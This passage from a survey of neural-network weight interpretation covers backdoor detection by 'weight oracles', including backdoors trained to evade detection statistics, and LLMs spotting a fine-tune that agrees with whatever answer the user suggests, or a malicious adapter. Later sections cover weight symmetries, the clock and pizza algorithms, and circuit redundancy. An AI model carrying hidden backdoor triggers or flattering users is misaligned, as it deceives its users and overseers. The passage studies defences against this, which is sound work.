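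The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The attention statistic measures how strong and concentrated the value and output matrices are.

| Backdoor | Total size of weights | Attention statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
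| Same, but trained to hide from the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Trigger in the first position, trained very weakly | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The oracle was more consistent than a hand-made statistic, which did slightly better on the backdoor it suited but no better than guessing on two others. The oracle's performance also dropped on those two. A trigger in the last position works mostly through the MLP layer, whereas many of the training faults involved attention. The researchers suspect that the oracle learned a rule of thumb for one route through the network rather than a general way to recognise backdoors. One of the harmless faults, a token that pushes the network towards a particular class, closely resembles a backdoor, so the test was less unfamiliar than it might seem.

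Starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers raised the AUROC on the standard backdoor to 0.974, but lowered it to 0.566 for triggers in the last position and to 0.496 for weak triggers. Learning to calculate with weights therefore doesn't automatically help a model find unfamiliar problems in them.

In a separate test with only the standard backdoor, the oracle caught 94% of the affected networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, about 95% of the flagged networks would be clean.

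A short program could exactly answer several of the questions put to the oracle, such as those about dead neurons and weight size. The oracle may have learned a better way to combine this information, but Kabra and colleagues didn't compare it with a smaller classifier trained on the same faults, so we don't know whether a language model is necessary. The oracle is never asked what the trigger is.

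### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Describing the difference between two versions of a model may be easier than describing a whole network, because everything that fine-tuning left alone cancels out. *Weight Oracles* describes Diff Interpretation Tuning (2025), a method that trains models to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed their own weights. Unlike a weight oracle, this method needs the original model for comparison.

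General-purpose language models can sometimes tell two fine-tuned versions of a model apart from their weights, without special training. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. One version in each pair had learned to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude could analyse the weights in Python but could not run the models, and it identified the agreeable version in all six attempts. It multiplied together the weights of each attention head and found that late heads in one version were much better at copying answer labels such as A, B, C and D.

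That is a sensible reason, but there were only three pairs, with two attempts on each. Kundu also points out that half the data used letters or numbers as answer labels, and that the agreeable copy's task was to repeat one of those labels, which made the difference unusually easy to see.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the harder task of identifying which of two adapters was malicious. Adapters are small sets of weights that modify a language model. Astra had to read the weights as text and couldn't run any code. It chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases, which would be unlikely by chance, but never worked out what the malicious adapters did. When one adapter contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance.

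### Reading weights without special training

Interest in programs that read weights grew in November 2026, when researchers at MIT reported that Astra could read the weights of small networks and describe what the networks did. Ahmed tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could do this by following the computation or mostly recognised familiar datasets.

Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude all the weights as text, with no code, images or class names. Claude had to say what data each network had learned from. The table shows some of the answers. The satellite test used a slightly different network and question from the others.

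| Training images | Change to the network | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | None | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Output classes reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weights shuffled within each array | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | None | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Fast food | None | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite photographs | None | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

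Reordering the classes was the most informative test. In the standard order, CIFAR-10's four vehicle classes are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7 and changed nothing else. Claude correctly found that these four outputs belonged together, which it must have learned from the weights. But it named the classes in the standard order, apparently from memory, so it described automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

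Claude made a similar mistake with the satellite network, which was over 99% accurate. It found a feature that responds to dark green and correctly linked it to output 4. That output stands for trees, but Claude called it "frog".

Claude was good at calculations that involve only a few numbers. For networks that had stopped training after three steps, it correctly inferred from the batch normalisation statistics that training had lasted about three steps. A running variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step, so after three steps it is about 0.9³ = 0.729 if the new data adds little.

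Ahmed concludes that Claude's performance is better described as "local arithmetic plus dataset priors" than as tracing the computation through the network. Claude's answers support this, since it often says in them that it examined the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle. But most of the tests had only one run, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The failures therefore don't show what a model could do with better tools or a smaller network. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

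Goworek and colleagues also found that much of the models' success came from reading the first layer. Astra and Claude both identified the game that each of four networks played in 12 out of 12 attempts, and fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. But the prompts stated what each input channel represented, and each first-layer weight belonged to a known square of the board. People can see much the same information in a simple heatmap of these weights, such as the position of the paddle at the bottom of the screen in Breakout.

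They then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment. Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found the nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player hit a mole by stepping on it. The player had to choose the "do nothing" action.

Python helps with deeper layers, but not with every question. Kundu removed the embeddings from three small language models and asked Claude to find the attention heads that copy earlier text. Claude included the correct head in all 15 attempts, by multiplying weight matrices much as human researchers do. But it said that every model had been trained on English, although one had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese written in Roman letters.

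### When to trust a description

A description of an unknown network is easiest to trust if it makes predictions that someone can check. Goworek and colleagues came closest to such a description with a Breakout network whose weights Astra had chosen itself, without any training. They asked Claude and another copy of Astra to each translate the network into a Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both programs also showed that the network ignores the bricks and only tracks the ball.

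But Astra had designed this network as a set of rules, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and the researchers didn't test whether either model could translate a trained network. Reading a trained network is much harder, because nobody designed its units to have separate, simple functions.

Before users could trust a weight oracle on an unknown network, it would have to work on networks of that size and architecture, including ones with faults unlike those in its training. It would also need to produce far fewer false alarms and identify a suspected trigger for someone to test. For a general-purpose model, users would need evidence that its answers don't depend on familiar datasets, such as correct class names after someone reorders the classes. Ahmed also suggests asking the model for the network's exact output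 on a specific input.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gives another reason for caution about language models' claims about what they can do with weights. It tested several models on 42 tasks, and even the best couldn't tell an impossible edit to a network from a difficult one.

Checking a description's predictions on ordinary inputs can't rule out a backdoor, because a description that omits the backdoor could be correct on every input without the trigger. To rule one out, the description would have to account for all the weights that could produce it. That is feasible when 96% of the weights are zero, as in Astra's Breakout network, but nobody in these studies has done it for a trained network.

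## What weights alone cannot settle

A network's weights and architecture determine its output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. Atkinson gives this as a reason to study weights alongside activations, since methods that rely on data can miss behaviour that only a very rare combination of properties would trigger. But the weights don't show which inputs the network will receive. They can also mislead people about the algorithm, because different weights can compute the same function and similar-looking weights can belong to different procedures.

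### Which pathways the inputs use

Suppose a neuron detects wolves by computing

max(0, 2e + 2s − 1)

where e is 1 if the photograph contains pointed ears and s is 1 if it contains snow. The two weights are equal, so a diagram would give ears and snow the same importance. But if every photograph in a collection contains snow, only the ears affect which photographs score highest. If every animal in the collection has pointed ears, only the snow does. And if ears and snow always appear together, one could remove either pathway and still pick out the same photographs.

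The claim that a network recognises wolves by the snow is about both the network and the photographs. Interference weights are also hard to recognise without data, because a large virtual weight has no effect if its two features are never active together.

### Different weights for the same function

Rankings by size are unreliable partly because one can rescale a ReLU neuron without changing the network's output, since max(0, 10z) = 10 × max(0, z). Suppose two hidden neurons, A and B, each connect one input to one output, and someone multiplies A's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10:

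| | Into A | Out of A | Into B | Out of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| After rescaling A | 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A has the larger outgoing weight before the change, and B does afterwards. The products of the weights along the two paths stay at 0.24 for A and 0.20 for B, so A has the larger expanded weight in both cases.

Any positive number would work in place of 10, so a network with 10,000 ReLU neurons has 10,000 scales that its function doesn't determine. Training often narrows the choice. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards balance. For A, the sum of squares is 0.73 before the change and about 9 after it. The smallest sum that leaves the function unchanged is 0.48, with both weights at about 0.49. Rankings in a network trained with weight decay are therefore less arbitrary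 than the example suggests, but they still depend on how the network was trained as well as what it computes.

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function either, and even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. A neuron's position therefore means nothing outside its own network, and anyone who compares two training runs has to match up the neurons first.

Programs that read weights also have to cope with the arbitrary order of neurons. Atkinson retrained the last layers of a small image classifier 60,000 times, each time to recognise one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and trained a second network to name the class from the new weights. The correct class was among the second network's top ten guesses for 47% of new classifiers. Adding reordered copies of the classifiers to the training data raised this to 86.2%. He then moved the neurons in one layer without moving their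 weights, which should scramble what a classifier does. The second network's accuracy fell but stayed much better than chance, so it must have relied partly on statistics that survive the scrambling.

Attention heads allow a wider range of changes. The attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, and for any invertible matrix M,

(W_Q M)(M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

For a head with an internal width of 64, M has 4,096 entries, which can be chosen almost freely without affecting the head's attention. (Models that rotate queries and keys by position allow far fewer choices, because M must also be compatible with the rotations.) It's therefore safer to read the product of the query and key matrices than either matrix alone, as with the value and output matrices.

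SVD of the product removes this freedom but can introduce another. If two singular values are equal, one can rotate their singular vectors together within the plane they span and get an equally valid decomposition. Nearly equal values make the vectors unstable. For example, the matrix

(2.01, 0)
(0, 1.99)

has singular vectors along the two axes. Replacing both zeros with 0.05 turns them by about 39 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 3 and 1, the same replacement would turn them by only 1.4 degrees. A label for one of two singular vectors with similar values may therefore describe an arbitrary mixture.

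| Change | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Signs, the spatial pattern of each grid, products along paths through the neuron | Rankings by size, L2 norms, singular values of single layers |
| Reordering neurons | The set of connections, singular values, products through the layer | Neuron numbers |
| Invertible change between queries and keys | The query-key product and the attention scores | Every entry of the separate matrices, and their singular values |
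| Rotating singular vectors with equal values | The singular values and the space the vectors span | The individual vectors and their labels |

A claim about what a network computes should rest on the quantities that stay the same. By this standard, the evidence for the curve detectors is good because it comes largely from the signs and shapes of the grids, while a list of a neuron's ten strongest inputs is weaker evidence.

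### The clock and the pizza

Even a pattern that survives all these changes may fit more than one algorithm. The best-known example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. There are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can run the models on every pair.

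In the networks they compared, the embeddings of the 59 numbers form circles. Each number a sits at the angle wa, where w is a whole-number multiple of 2π/59, and a network normally has several circles with different values of w. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this circular structure as a regular finding across many studies, in the last layer's weights as well as the embeddings. (Not every network has it. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict definition of a circle.)

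A network with circular embeddings could add the numbers in two ways. In the clock procedure, it adds the two angles and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can do this.

In the pizza procedure, the network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies at half the angle of a + b, or directly opposite, so the network then has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t. ReLUs can supply the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). (Expanded weights would miss this step, because the two paths cancel.) The score becomes

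|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the midpoint, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, four pairs that add up to 8 give these scores for the correct answer:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the answer. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another.

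Zhong and colleagues tested for this contrast by measuring how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. A ratio near 0 suggests the pizza procedure, because the score then depends mainly on a − b. They also compared the gradients for the two embeddings. The pizza procedure uses only the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect. In the clock procedure, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

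| Network | Variation ratio | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.17 | 99.37% |
| Ordinary attention | 0.85 | 33.36% |

By both measures, the network with constant attention followed the pizza procedure and the other network was closer to the clock. When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%.

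The two networks' weights differ beyond the embeddings, so someone who worked through every layer could in principle tell them apart. But a picture of the embeddings alone, the part with the most obvious structure, wouldn't be enough.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single strategy. Each neuron follows one frequency and responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies leaves only the correct answer. Remainders identify a number in a similar way. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

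Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the clock doesn't arise naturally in trained networks. They grouped the neurons by frequency and applied principal component analysis to the weighted sums that enter the ReLUs. These sums filled a disc, as they would if the network had added the two embeddings. They should have traced a circle if attention had already added the angles. The sums filled a disc with both constant and ordinary attention, including in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the pizza and the clock. In both networks, the neurons were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which had seemed to be a sign of the pizza.

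This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network begin the computation in the same way. But two networks can share a disc at this stage and still differ in how much their final scores depend on the distance between the inputs, so the result is compatible with the differences Zhong and colleagues measured. Whether those differences amount to two algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. The older label is still in use. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) calls the standard network's mechanism the clock.

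A poor choice of basis can also make one algorithm look like two. Researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use every frequency, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difference to the basis used in the analysis. Multiplication becomes addition if one replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the exponent that gives the number when applied to a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3²⁺³ = 3⁵ = 5. A pattern that is simple when the numbers are ordered by exponent can look like a mixture of all frequencies when they are in their usual order.

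### Different circuits for the same computation

People can also mistake differences between circuits for differences in what a network does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target word next. The task was always the same, but the researchers drew the words from four bands according to how common they were in the models' training text. A fifth set of prompts mixed the bands.

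An automated method called ACDC extracted the circuits. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and the routes between them as edges. For each edge, it replaces the signal with one from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the model's output hardly changes. Three samples of prompts for each of the five sets gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total. ACDC works on activations rather than weights, but all 15 circuits from a given model share the same weights.

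Circuits from different bands looked different, and two circuits from the same band shared slightly more of their edges than two from different bands. If rare words needed their own mechanism, the edges ACDC chose only for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. The researchers tested this by adding each band's specific edges to the edges all five sets shared.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on others |
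|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The edges supposedly specific to one band helped almost as much on other bands, while the same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". Most of the specific edges didn't reappear when they ran ACDC on a new sample from the same band.

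Redundancy can explain this. Suppose either of two routes is enough to copy a word. ACDC can remove whichever route it tests first, but then has to keep the other. A small difference between prompts can change which route it keeps, even though the model has both. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the common core lacked.

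The researchers also checked that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP layers there did the reverse. ACDC's circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated circuits for the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

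But the circuits in the Pythia models aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rare ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, specific edges again transferred well, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Also, each node was a whole attention head or MLP layer, so different features inside it could still handle rare and common words.

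A diagram of only a network's strongest weights also shows a subset, so two different diagrams may show alternative parts of one redundant computation. It helps to test a circuit with only its own edges. Many studies use a looser test, which keeps every output of a component if the circuit includes at least one of its edges. Under the looser test, the common core in the Pythia models appeared 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate than it was with its own edges alone.

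### What each check adds

Researchers have four main ways to test a claim based on weights, each of which rules out different mistakes.

| Check | What success shows | How the claim could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on new inputs | The explanation holds beyond the examples that suggested it | Another mechanism makes the same predictions |
| Ablation | The network relies on the part in question | The part does something other than what the label says |
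| Hand-built copy | The proposed mechanism is sufficient for the behaviour | The network uses a different mechanism |
| Retraining under a changed condition | The condition affects whether the structure forms | The structure forms but the network makes little use of it |

A prediction is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. The clock and pizza algorithms can both add perfectly with several circles, so high accuracy doesn't favour either. Keeping only one circle distinguishes them, because only the pizza formula predicts failures at particular differences between the two inputs. But correct predictions on ordinary inputs can't rule out a backdoor, and cryptographic work shows that inspecting the weights can also miss some hidden behaviour.

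Ablation tests the network itself, but it can hide a part's importance if another route takes over. The result also depends on what replaces the removed signal. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used signals from corrupted prompts, they found that specific edges had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band over other bands. The advantage disappeared when they used zeros, which they take as evidence that it was an artefact. This is convincing for the 160M model, where the edges still added 12.7 points both on their own band and on others. With zeros, the edges in the three largest models added less than half a point on any band, so there was hardly any effect left to compare.

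Researchers can also keep the proposed mechanism and remove everything else. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of a transformer that adds numbers and variables, ran only the second layer's value-output product and MLP, followed by the unembedding, on every pair of numbers. These components alone were 99.94% accurate at modular addition, so they are sufficient for the sums, though the result doesn't show how the MLP computes them.

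A hand-built copy, like the artificial curve detectors, needs to match more than the original's final answers, because hand-built versions of the clock and pizza algorithms could both get every sum right. It should also reproduce finer details, such as how the score for the correct answer varies with the distance between the inputs.

Retraining can show why a structure forms. In weight banding, for example, rotating the training images also rotated the stripes. Zhong and colleagues retrained their transformers with different mixtures of learned and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention scored as pizzas and those with mostly learned attention scored as clocks, with a fairly sharp change between the two. In wider networks, the change came at a larger share of learned attention. The researchers suggest that the procedure depends on whether attention or the linear layers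 contribute more to the computation. But retraining produces a new network, so testing whether the original relies on a structure still requires an experiment on the original.
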